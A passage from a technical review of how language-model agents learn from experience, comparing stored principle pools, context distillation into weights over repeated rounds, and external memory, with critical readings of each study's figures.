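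The ordinary EvolveR agent already trains on principles it writes itself. In the Pinkerton example, it writes two before it searches the pool, one of them about identifying the first woman in a role at a historical organisation. The model generates these principles, so they are not masked. The experiment therefore compares an agent that trains on its own draft principles with one that also trains on the retrieved versions, which is a narrower contrast than absorption against no absorption.

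The test also doesn't compare the two agents with the pool of principles switched off, which is when absorption should matter most. Wu and colleagues mention no change apart from the unmasking, so the absorbing agent presumably still looked up principles during the test. An agent that can look up advice has little to gain from also having it in its weights.

Other methods, such as context distillation, train the behaviour directly. *SIRI* (2026), for instance, trains an agent to reproduce the actions that a stored skill led to, with the skill removed from the prompt. EvolveR's result is weak evidence about such methods because EvolveR tested a different training signal.

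### The agent without its pool

Wu and colleagues did switch off the pool for the ordinary agent. It had trained with principles available, and its average score fell from 0.382 to 0.340 when it could no longer retrieve them. Scores fell further for smaller models, from 0.270 to 0.123 with 1.5 billion weights and from 0.150 to 0.078 with 0.5 billion.

The 0.340 score is relevant to absorption because some experience can reach the weights even when the principles are masked. Reinforcement learning strengthens the searches and answers that followed good advice, and the agent may keep those habits after the advice is gone. Wu and colleagues report a score of 0.325 for reinforcement learning without any principles, so training with principles appears to have left a benefit of 0.015 in the weights.

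But 0.325 is the same as the average that Jin and colleagues published for *Search-R1* trained with PPO. EvolveR uses GRPO, and *Search-R1* scored 0.336 with that algorithm. (*Search-E1* (2026) lists the same two figures, and its own method reaches 0.440 with a model of that size.) Measured against the GRPO run, the benefit shrinks to 0.004, and EvolveR's initial fine-tuning on attempts by GPT-4o might account for a difference of that size. The comparison gives almost no evidence that the lessons themselves reached the weights.

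EvolveR's test doesn't show that absorption is impossible, either. The agent had trained with the pool and earned small rewards for searching it, so working without it was unfamiliar. An agent trained to work without such help may do better. *SKILL0* (2026) gradually withdraws written skills during training, and in a simulated household its agent finally scored 87.9% without them and 86.3% with them. In *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026), a model trained with the help of stored experience beat one trained by plain GRPO when neither had access to stored experience.

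The external pool of principles does rather well in EvolveR's own comparisons. An agent that retrieved principles but had no reinforcement learning (only, it seems, the initial fine-tuning) scored 0.357, compared with 0.340 for an agent that had reinforcement learning but no access to its principles at the test. An agent with both scored highest, at 0.382.

### The quality of the lessons

Whether absorption helps also depends on what there is to absorb. Wu and colleagues compared principles that the agent wrote for itself with principles by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini:

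| Weights in the agent's model | Self-written principles | Teacher-written principles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.150 | 0.220 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.270 | 0.290 |
| 3 billion | 0.382 | 0.370 |

EvolveR concludes that a model eventually learns more from its own lessons than from a teacher's, because its own suit its way of reasoning and its particular mistakes. The paper calls this fit cognitive alignment. The result for the smallest model is convincing, since the teacher's principles improved its score on all seven test sets. The results for the larger models are less convincing. At 1.5 billion weights, about four fifths of the teacher's advantage comes from Bamboogle, where it amounts to 14 questions. At 3 billion, the self-written principles were ahead by 7.5 points on PopQA and behind by 5.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and their average lead of 0.012 is about as small as the effect of absorption.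 It is safe to say that a very weak model writes poor lessons for itself, but there is little evidence that a slightly stronger one does better without a teacher.

The researchers sorted 100 principles from the pool by hand into three categories: correct and usable, correct but too vague to guide an action, and wrong or misleading. Among principles with scores from 0.30 to 0.44, 26% were usable, 50% were too vague and 24% were wrong or misleading. Among those with scores from 0.44 to 0.75, 82% were usable, 10% were too vague and 8% were wrong or misleading.

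The scoring rule thus sorts the principles quite well, even though it assigns credit crudely. But the sample is small. If each group had 50 principles, 12 were misleading in the low-scoring group and 4 in the high-scoring group. The low-scoring group was also above the pruning threshold, so its principles stayed in the pool, where the agent could retrieve them and, in the absorption experiment, train on them. Raising the threshold to 0.44 would remove many of them, but new principles start at 0.5, and a single failure would then eliminate one.

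A high score does not make a principle relevant to the question at hand. One principle, with a score of 0.80, is to confirm which actor played a character before relying on that information. This helps with questions about television series but not with a question about the Pinkerton agency. The score estimates how well a principle has worked on average over its past uses, whereas the proposed relevance model would have to predict how well it fits one particular question. A system that absorbs principles would probably need both.

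Finally, Wu and colleagues followed the 3-billion-weight agent as its pool grew, testing it on a tenth of the validation questions from six benchmarks:

| Principles in the pool | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4,213 | 0.301 |
| 13,435 | 0.372 |
| 23,448 | 0.382 |
| 32,805 | 0.396 |
| 45,083 | 0.410 |
| 49,934 | 0.387 |

Searching the largest pool still took only 0.2 seconds. EvolveR presents these figures as strong evidence that the system withstands the noise that builds up in a large pool. Performance didn't collapse, but the pool grew while reinforcement learning was also changing the weights, so the rise from 0.301 to 0.410 may have come more from training than from the extra principles. Testing one fixed version of the model with pools of different sizes would separate the two effects. The fall of 2.3 points at the end could be chance or the start of a decline, and there are no later measurements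 to show which.

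## Distilling experience into weights, once and repeatedly

Wu and colleagues trained EvolveR's model to write out its principles, whereas context distillation trains a model to act on a principle that is no longer in its context. A single round of distillation can move most of the benefit of an agent's experience into its weights, at least for tasks the agent has already attempted. Repeated rounds have worked in some experiments and failed badly in others.

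### A teacher with notes and a student without

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, a way to get the effect of a long prompt without loading it every time. Their prompt was fourteen conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On many of their tests, though not all, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), Gou, Tu and colleagues credit Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong with formalising the method in 2022 for instructions, worked examples and scratchpads (a model's written working).

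The method can use one model in two roles. The teacher and student start with the same weights, but only the teacher has the extra text in its context. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its next-token probabilities are nearly the same as the teacher's. In the billing example, the teacher has the note about cents and gives most of its probability to 2000, while the student gives 20 a higher probability than 2000. The teacher's probabilities serve as the target, so nobody has to supply the correct line of code, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

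### Two losses

The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over every possible next token a. D(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more, but it is generally not equal to D(q ‖ p). *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses D to define two kinds of context distillation. Below, pₜ is the teacher's probabilities at step t and qₜ is the student's.

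In off-policy distillation, the teacher does the task:

L_off(θ) = E_{H ∼ teacher} Σₜ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

The teacher works through the task with its lessons in context, which produces a record H. The loss adds up the gap between teacher and student over the steps of that record, and E averages the total over many records. The gap is the forward KL divergence, which takes the teacher's probabilities first. It is large when the student gives low probability to something the teacher often does.

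In on-policy distillation, the student does the task:

L_on(θ) = E_{H ∼ student} Σₜ D(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

The student works without the lessons. The teacher has the lessons in context and computes its own probabilities at each step of the student's record. The reverse KL divergence measures the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, and it is large when the student often does something that the teacher would seldom do.

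Suppose the teacher writes a charge as 2000 half the time and calls a conversion function the other half, while the student writes 2000 in 99% of cases. The forward KL divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the student much less for rarely calling the conversion function.

On-policy training lets the student practise in the situations its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes. A student that has seen only a competent teacher's attempts may do badly after making a mistake. But off-policy training shows the student a good attempt from start to finish, which corrections to a bad attempt can't do.

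### One round on software and games

Gou and colleagues wanted to distil an agent's experience without running the agent again, because a single trial of a real task may need a laboratory test or a lawyer's review. They used 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games.

The agent first attempts each task several times with its earlier attempts in context. For the software tasks, the researchers allowed up to ten trials in a run. They kept one record per task, always one in which the agent failed at least once before getting a fix accepted. The average record has about 60 turns and 82,000 tokens.

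The teacher then reads a condensed version of the whole record and goes back through it from the beginning. At each point it writes down what it would do next. Nobody carries out that decision. The record continues with what the agent did at the time, and the teacher decides again at the next point. The student trains on the teacher's decisions without seeing the condensed record:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(a′ₜ | hₜ)

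Here hₜ is the record up to step t, a′ₜ is the teacher's decision and π_θ is the probability that the student gives it. Averaged over the teacher's possible decisions, this equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant. (To save computation, the researchers pack many of these decisions into one long training text, which makes the match approximate.)

| | Software tasks solved at the first try | Average game score |
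|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Untrained, experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned directly on the records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Distilled | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Having its experience in context raised the agent's score on the software tasks from 5.3 to 76.4. Distillation raised it to 51.4, keeping 64.8% of that gain, and kept 93.4% of the gain on the games. Direct fine-tuning kept only 3.8% on the software tasks and slightly lowered the game score, probably because much of each record consists of failed attempts, which fine-tuning teaches the model to repeat.

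Reinforcement learning did worse even with many more trials, reaching 17.7% on the software tasks with 9.6 times as many and 29.9 on the games with 57.2 times as many. These comparisons count trials but not the teacher's work. The software records contain 61.7 million tokens, and the teacher wrote up to 2.79 times that many in addition. When the teacher wrote a sixteenth as much, the student kept only 31.8% of the gain. The method uses computation to reduce the number of trials needed, which makes sense when trials are expensive.

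Gou and colleagues also tried letting the teacher continue for several steps while the model imagined the environment's replies. In one imagined game, the reply to "dance" was that the player can't dance here, but it awarded ten points. The teacher concluded that silly actions score points and tried singing. Across five games, students trained on these imagined continuations kept an average of 57.3% of the gain, compared with 83.8% for students trained on single decisions.

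The main results come from tasks the agent had practised on. On 494 new software tasks, distillation raised the success rate from 4.6% to 8.8%, and the improvement was about the same when the code repository was also new. The rate nearly doubled, but the gain was 4 points, compared with 46 on the practised tasks. Most of what went into the weights was evidently specific to those tasks. That might not matter to a company whose agent does similar jobs every week. The result only modestly supports Xu and colleagues' argument that weights generalise where notes do not, and the experiment didn't test whether notes from the practised tasks would have helped as much on the new ones.

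The selection of records also matters, because the agent had failed and then succeeded on every software task in the set. Experience helps more than usual on such tasks. The models are internal to ByteDance, so the experiment is hard for others to repeat exactly.

### Updating the lessons during training

A teacher's lessons can go out of date as the student improves. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the lessons during training. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a checker marks the answers. The model compares its successes with its failures and writes lessons about that problem. From time to time, it also draws broader lessons from groups of similar problems. The teacher reads these lessons as it judges the student's next attempts. Salesforce's *Can Language Models Remember What They Learn?* compares the memory to a notebook that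 the model needs only while learning.

The baseline is SDPO, an on-policy method in which the teacher sees only feedback on the current attempts, or a successful attempt from the same batch. With the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, the scores were:

| | Science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.9 | 27.1 |
| Frozen model, growing memory | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Trained model, fixed memory | 65.0 | 47.5 |
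| SDPO, no stored memory | 74.4 | 47.9 |
| Memory discarded after every step | 75.7 | 48.1 |
| Full method | 77.2 | 51.7 |

For a second model, OLMo3-Instruct-7B, the full method raised SDPO's scores from 69.5 to 73.3 in science and from 45.0 to 51.1 in programming.

Keeping lessons from one step to the next added 1.5 points in science and 3.6 in programming (last two rows). The rest of the full method's improvement over the untrained model came from training on checked attempts and reflecting on the current batch, so accumulated experience accounts for much less than the total gain.

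More surprisingly, a student whose teacher had the fixed memory in its context scored 9.4 points lower in science than one whose teacher had no stored memory. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between the memory and the model. But the model wrote that memory before training, so the lessons may have been poor from the start.

Liu and colleagues also found that SDPO narrows the range of answers a model gives. On questions about materials science, taking the best of 16 attempts was no better than taking a majority vote, because the attempts hardly differed. Their method preserved more variety and solved 9–14% more of the problems at least once in 16 tries. An agent that keeps learning from its own attempts needs this variety, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success it can learn from.

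The model in the paper repeatedly attempts a fixed set of problems with checkable answers, none of which requires a long series of actions. The paper doesn't claim to have solved self-improvement for agents.

### Rewriting experience before training on it

Some researchers turn the experience into better training text instead of using a teacher. *Parameters as Agentic Memory* does this for long conversations with a method called REMO. It cuts a dialogue into overlapping windows and rewrites each one from several points of view, such as how it connects to other turns. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the rewritten text. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, REMO outperformed systems that look up stored text, especially on questions about time.

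Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) measured how much the rewriting contributes in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their system, SEAL, gives a 7-billion-weight model a short encyclopaedia passage. The model writes its own training text about the passage, called a self-edit, and trains an adapter on it. The model must then answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

The untrained model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%, which was about as disappointing as the result of direct fine-tuning for Gou and colleagues. Training on a list of implications that the model drew from the passage gave 39.7%, and implications written by the larger model GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the self-edits that led to the best answers. After two rounds, training on the model's self-edits gave 47.0%.

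Changing the instructions helped even more. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it scored 49.4% without reinforcement learning and 55.6% after two rounds of it. The form of the training text clearly matters a lot, and the model doesn't find the best form on its own.

Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on eight passages, one after another, without any measures against forgetting. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) describes this forgetting as a key limitation of SEAL and adds a check that each self-edit must pass before the system keeps it.

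SEAL's passages came from outside the model, and no passage influenced the next. The decline is therefore due to forgetting, not to the feedback that arises when an agent's last lessons change the weights it uses to write the next ones.

### Three rounds of absorption

Chen and colleagues studied that feedback directly. Their agent answers questions by searching and reading the web, running Python, searching academic papers and opening files. In each round, the agent works through training questions and a language model turns the records into lessons. Distillation then produces the next version of the agent, which starts the next round without the lessons.

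They ran three rounds with two models, of 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on 15,000 training examples from five public datasets. DeepSeek-V4, a much stronger model, wrote the lessons in most of the experiments. The tests were WebWalkerQA, which resembles part of the training data, and GAIA and BrowseComp-ZH, which don't. BrowseComp-ZH was too hard to be informative, as every version of the agent scored below 7%.

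The researchers first used on-policy distillation to compare training on principles with training on detailed records. The records helped in the first round, but by later rounds the agent performed worse than before any training. In a sample of these records, 74.4% contained a web address or domain and 93.9% contained a name or phrase specific to one question. Such details are little help with other questions. Only 3.7% of the records contained anything like a reusable strategy, compared with 84.0% of the principles. The benefit of principles lasted longer, so the researchers used them in the remaining experiments.

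### Choosing lessons at each step

The next comparison was between two ways of giving the teacher its principles. A fixed block keeps the same principles in the teacher's context for the whole task. In step-wise selection, a language model reads the record so far and picks the principles that fit the current step. This selector is a relevance model like the one Wu and colleagues proposed, but it chooses what the teacher reads.

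The difference was large even after one round. When the 4-billion-weight model wrote and selected its own lessons, the agent scored 31.2% on WebWalkerQA with step-wise selection and 23.2% with a fixed block, so the benefit of step-wise selection doesn't depend on having a stronger model select the lessons.

By the third round, agents trained with a fixed block were guessing in 63.82% of cases, answering without having used any tool. Agents trained with step-wise selection never did this. Chen and colleagues explain that a fixed block includes lessons about when to stop searching and answer. These lessons may be sound for that step, but the teacher is given them before the search has begun, which shifts its probabilities toward answering, and the student learns to do the same.

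WebWalkerQA scores for the 4-billion-weight model, with lessons by DeepSeek-V4, were as follows. The untrained model scored 16.6%.

| Teacher's lessons | Attempts used for training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block | Student's (on-policy) | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| Fixed block | Teacher's (off-policy) | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| Selected at each step | Student's (on-policy) | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
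| Selected at each step | Teacher's (off-policy) | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |

Step-wise selection mattered more than the choice between on-policy and off-policy training. With it, both methods still scored about twice as high as the untrained model after three rounds, but off-policy training did worse than the untrained model when step-wise selection was removed.

The off-policy agent with a fixed block is a worrying case because it reached its best score just before it collapsed. Chen and colleagues also tested their off-policy agents with lessons in context, and those results explain the collapse. After round 2, this agent scored 31.0% without lessons but only 14.1% with them. The agent with lessons is the teacher for the next round, so round 3 began with a teacher much worse than the student.

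The same pattern holds in all four off-policy settings for which the paper reports both figures. Each cell gives the teacher's WebWalkerQA score, followed by the score of the student it trained:

| Teacher's lessons | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed block, by DeepSeek-V4 | 28.1 → 31.0 | 14.1 → 12.8 |
| Fixed block, by the agent's own model | 19.9 → 18.7 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| Selected at each step, by DeepSeek-V4 | 31.5 → 30.7 | 34.6 → 33.1 |
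| Selected at each step, by the agent's own model | 32.1 → 28.5 | 31.3 → 30.0 |

The student always ends up within four points of its teacher, so a developer can predict whether the next round will succeed by testing the agent with its new lessons in context. Testing it only without the lessons, as users see it, would not have revealed the coming collapse. In the error-feedback model, absorption can damage the agent's ability to use lessons, and that damage carries over to the next round even if the lessons are good.

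A later method, *ReSAIL* (2026), addresses this problem by adding training that preserves the agent's ability to use lessons in its context. It also prioritizes the parts of the experience where the lessons change what the teacher would do. In a simulated household and a text-based crafting game, it sustained its gains over three rounds.

### The teacher's attempts or the student's

Even with step-wise selection, performance fell from round to round under on-policy training, while it held steady or improved under off-policy training. Chen and colleagues argue that an on-policy teacher can only react to what the student has already done. If the student has spent ten steps searching for the wrong thing, the teacher can suggest a better eleventh step, but the student never sees a search that was well planned from the start. After one on-policy update, the student also averaged 21.9 turns per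 question, compared with 2.5 for the untrained model and 4.5 for the teacher. Those long records take a lot of compute to produce and are full of mistakes.

Off-policy training had another advantage in these experiments, because the researchers discarded the teacher's failed attempts before training, whereas an on-policy student trains on its failures too. Some of the difference may come from this filtering.

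The paper is also inconsistent about which model was the teacher. Its main text describes the teacher as the student's own model with lessons in its context, but its statement on the use of language models lists DeepSeek-V4 as having generated teacher trajectories. If DeepSeek-V4 produced the off-policy attempts, the student learned from a far more capable model, and the result would have less to do with self-improvement.

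The final differences are moderate. In round 3, the off-policy agent led by 33.1 to 31.5 on WebWalkerQA and by 33.3 to 25.6 on GAIA. With the 8-billion-weight model, it led by 34.6 to 32.2 on WebWalkerQA and by 29.8 to 23.9 on GAIA. This version of GAIA has 103 questions, so a lead of 7.7 points is about eight questions. Each setting also has only one reported result per round. The off-policy agent led in all four comparisons, which makes the finding more credible, but repeated training runs would be better evidence.

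Chen and colleagues studied only web research and did not vary the size of the pool or the quality of the selector. They warn that a more stable method would absorb unsafe or mistaken lessons just as stably, and they recommend auditing the pool.

### A disagreement about on-policy training

Other researchers have recommended on-policy distillation because it causes less forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's solution to each problem and trained the student on its own attempts. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the expert solutions.

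Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model to use software tools raised its score on that skill from 42.9% to 63.2%, but lowered its average on six tests of older abilities from 65.5% to 56.0%. Self-distillation raised the tool-use score to 70.6% and left the average on older abilities at 65.4%. When one model was taught tool use, science and medicine in sequence, self-distillation largely preserved each skill while the model learned the next. With fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to another.

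Part of the explanation is that expert solutions differ from what the model would write itself. Fine-tuning moved the model to a KL divergence of 1.26 from its starting point, while the teacher with a solution in its context was only 0.68 away. Chen and colleagues' off-policy method avoids much of this problem if the student's own model wrote the attempts. But when Shenfeld and colleagues tried off-policy training on their own teacher's attempts, it still did worse than on-policy training.

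Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, model reasoning as a route through a network of states, with easy moves inside each cluster of states and a few difficult moves between clusters. The teacher gets a hint listing the difficult moves on a correct route. The teacher differs from the student only at the states where those moves begin, so distillation changes the student only there. Fine-tuning on the full route changes the student at every state along the way, including easy moves that other tasks rely on. In this theoretical model, both methods can learn a single task, but fine-tuning can make the student forget earlier ones.

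The proof assumes that every hint comes from a correct route and that the student already has some small chance of making each difficult move. An agent that writes its own lessons can't count on either. The theory also predicts that a method that changes the student so little will leave some of its original errors in place, which fits Chen and colleagues' complaint about training on flawed attempts.

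The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. After a single round of step-wise distillation, Chen and colleagues' on-policy agent was ahead on WebWalkerQA, by 35.0 to 30.6, and about level on GAIA. It fell behind only in later rounds. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained in several stages, but each stage used new solutions from an outside source, so a flaw in the model after one stage could not degrade the training data for the next. Shenfeld and colleagues' attempts were also short, often a single tool call or an answer to one question, which gave the student few chances to go wrong, while Chen and colleagues allowed up to 100 steps.

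Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model kept its unrelated abilities, while Chen and colleagues tested whether their agent kept improving at web research. Off-policy training might have weakened some of that agent's other abilities without the tests detecting it. Neither experiment focused on safety behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues did find one kind of feedback within a single stage. When the teacher always had the student's latest weights, small random changes reinforced each other and training became unstable. A teacher with the original weights was stable but fell behind the student. The best results came from a teacher that followed the student with a delay, because its weights were a moving average of the student's recent ones. Self-distillation also worked better in larger models. With 3 billion weights, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the model was not good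 enough at learning from an example in its context. It did 4 points better than fine-tuning with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues' models may simply have been rather small for on-policy training, although they belong to a newer generation.

Gou and colleagues found the largest gap between off-policy and on-policy training. On two games, their off-policy method kept 96.7% and 98.4% of the gain from experience, while an on-policy version with the same computation kept 9.1% and 0.4%. They hypothesize that a student without the experience almost never makes the clever moves that the experience suggests, so its attempts give the teacher almost nothing to reinforce.

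Chen and colleagues' explanation looks incomplete, because the teacher in Gou and colleagues' successful method also makes isolated decisions at points in an imperfect record and never demonstrates a whole attempt. If isolated corrections were the main weakness of on-policy training, that method should have performed poorly too.

The direction of the divergence may matter more. Gou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both paired the student's attempts with reverse KL and the teacher's decisions with forward KL, so their comparisons changed two things at once. Shenfeld and colleagues present their method with reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. They also taught their model facts about natural disasters in 2025, starting from a score of 0% on questions about them. Self-distillation raised the score to 89%, compared with 91% when the model had the right article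 in its context and 9% after training on the plain text of the articles. So training on the student's own attempts can teach it something it would never have produced, at least when the answers are short. Testing forward KL on the student's attempts in a long task, over several rounds, would help separate the two explanations.

Repeated absorption can go well for a while. Gou and colleagues ran five rounds on six games, clearing the old experience each time, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. The agent played the same six games throughout, and their true scores gave it an outside check on its lessons in every round. Five rounds is few for an agent in daily use, which would pass that number within a week if it trained every night.

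## How well external memory works instead

An agent with frozen weights can keep every lesson it has stored. But a lesson affects its behaviour only when the harness loads it into the context, where old and new lessons compete for limited space. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, tested whether this competition causes forgetting even though the weights stay fixed.

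### Forgetting with frozen weights

A frozen model, Qwen-Plus, was given 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, with a single memory pool for both. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, it first had to put objects in places and later had to wash objects before placing them. Without memory, it succeeded at 95% of the placing tasks and 54% of the cleaning tasks. In BabyAI, a simple world of rooms and doors, it first did a mix of tasks and then searched for objects. Its success rates without memory were 70% and 49%, respectively.

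The pool held either the full record of each attempt or about three short lessons drawn from it. For an agent that practises on task A and then on task B, the study defines

forward transfer = accuracy on B after A and B − accuracy on B after B alone

backward transfer = accuracy on A after A and B − accuracy on A after A alone

Negative backward transfer is forgetting. Success rates on the harder task in each environment were:

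| | Practice on this task only | Practice on the easier task first | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, records | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, records | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

Records of placing tasks show the agent picking something up and putting it down, with no washing in between. Adding these records did no harm on cleaning tasks that the model could already do without memory, but success fell by 26.1 points on the ones it couldn't do.

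Hu, Long and Wang conclude that abstract lessons are safer to reuse across tasks. Their figures support this, but forward transfer is the difference between two scores, and lessons gained partly because their starting score was lower. In ALFWorld, records and lessons had almost the same final score. The best score in the table came from a pool that held only records of the same task, which suggests keeping a separate pool for each kind of task.

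The same problem affects their clearest case of forgetting. When they stored each lesson separately instead of in one bundle per attempt, the BabyAI agent had the largest forward transfer of all, +15.0, but this was a rise from 32% to 47%, still below the 49% the model scores with no memory. Its success on the earlier errands fell from 75.5% to 65.5%. The old lessons were still in the pool, but 200 searches had added so much near-identical advice about searching that the agent kept retrieving that instead.

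Looking up lessons every four steps, instead of once at the start, raised the ALFWorld score on cleaning tasks from 55.0% to 79.5%. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that choosing lessons at each step helps. When the pool also held lessons from placing tasks, the agent still scored 78.0%, the highest of any agent with a mixed pool, although its forward transfer was slightly negative. In BabyAI, frequent lookup was no better than bundling.

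All these figures are averages of two runs on 100 test tasks. If the attempts were independent, a difference between two scores near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The study also used only one model and a retrieval method that matches words, which is poor at telling similar lessons apart. It is good evidence that external memory can cause forgetting, but it doesn't show how common or severe forgetting is in other systems.

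### Rewriting the lessons

Hu, Long and Wang's agent did not revise its lessons after writing them, but many systems have the model revise its notes after every job. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how repeated revision affects the notes.

One experiment used 19 puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. The researchers showed it the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and had it update its notes after each. By the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles in a single pass, it still solved all 19.

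Over ten repetitions with a larger set of 33 puzzles, accuracy averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of notes and 38.5% after ten rounds. The researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved without memory, which may inflate the 58.5%. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% doesn't have this problem, because the agent had notes in both cases.

To find the cause, they restricted what the model could do at each update:

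| Update rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points and hiding the old notes gained another 20, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step. Earlier mistakes seem to have shaped later notes, which is the carry-over in the error-feedback model. Even the best notes did worse than the records, so some information was also lost when the model first summarised a record.

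Notes also went wrong by merging lessons from different kinds of puzzle or losing the conditions under which a lesson applied. The billing agent's note might start as "When calling a billing function in this repository, give the amount in cents" and, after several revisions, become "Give amounts in cents".

The pattern held in other environments. In ALFWorld, agents scored 17–38 points lower with notes updated batch by batch than with notes written from the whole pool at once. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded at 54% of ALFWorld tasks without memory, 58–85% with lessons from three published methods, and 90% with all its records in context. In AppWorld, however, where agents operate simulated phone apps, lessons worked best for two of the four models.

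Stronger models delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four frontier models full control of their own notes, and all four improved before getting worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and fell back to 48%, which was still above its score without memory. Very long prompts made little difference to accuracy, so length was not the main cause of the decline.

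*AtomMem* (2026) found something similar in memory for conversations. A version that revised a stored fact only when new information contradicted it made 301 changes and outperformed a version that made 959.

External memory can preserve an agent's mistakes. The puzzle solutions in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' main experiment were correct, but a working agent also stores its failures. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents* summarises a study by Zidi Xiong and colleagues in which agents closely copied stored cases similar to the current one, even when the stored cases were bad. Storing every attempt gave worse results than adding nothing to memory, while storing only attempts that passed a strict check improved performance by an average of 10%. Records also accumulate without limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need abstractions.

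### Reading records and training on principles

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training, where the gains from principles outlasted those from detailed records.

Both results can hold because a model uses the two kinds of experience differently when it reads them than when it trains on them. An agent with a record in its context can follow the useful steps and ignore a web address from another question. Training on behaviour shaped by that record changes weights the agent uses for every question, and no later step removes the irrelevant details.

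Another difference is that Chen and colleagues' system wrote its principles afresh from new records in every round, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues' agents repeatedly revised the same notes. The type of task also matters. Hu, Long and Wang's records helped the agent most on tasks of the same kind and misled it on different ones.

These findings suggest keeping the records, writing principles directly from them when needed, and using the principles for any training. This is an inference from separate experiments, because none of the three studies compared all these options in one agent. The findings also don't settle Xu and colleagues' argument that some skills can't be held in notes at all.

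### Notes as a guide to behaviour

A note may improve an agent's score for reasons other than its content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (ICML 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tampered with agents' stored experience to see whether performance changed. The study covers four memory systems, 13 models and nine environments.

The researchers call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does. To test this, they emptied the agent's records, shuffled the steps in them, or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied its lessons, garbled important parts, swapped in irrelevant advice, or replaced the text with strings of symbols.

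Damaging the records lowered performance on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The lessons may have been redundant because the records already contained everything the agent needed, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols had hardly any effect and sometimes helped slightly. Some of the benefit apparently came from having any text in that place, regardless of its content.

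EvolveR's score dropped when Wu and colleagues switched off its pool of principles, but only a test with irrelevant principles would show whether their content mattered. Zhao and colleagues tampered with both records and lessons on two of the same test sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, using 100 questions from each, and scores moved by at most 5 points. But their agents, unlike EvolveR's, had no special training in using lessons.

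Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why models make little use of stored lessons. Many lessons are too vague to guide an action, models give more weight to the current attempt, and models can already answer some questions without help. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of their lessons.

Success rates are a coarse measure of how much lessons influence an agent. A garbled lesson could change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds, or it could help on some tasks and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues found tasks where an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, for instance because it trusted a remembered page layout instead of checking the page.

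An engineer who reads the billing agent's notes therefore learns what text the agent had, which is weaker evidence of what it will do. A harmful note still needs attention because the agent may follow it, but finding only harmless notes is just mildly reassuring. The engineer can test whether the agent follows a note by changing "cents" to "dollars" in a safe copy of the system and checking whether the charges change. A note that specific may well influence the agent more than the vague lessons in the study did.

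### Corrections and deletions

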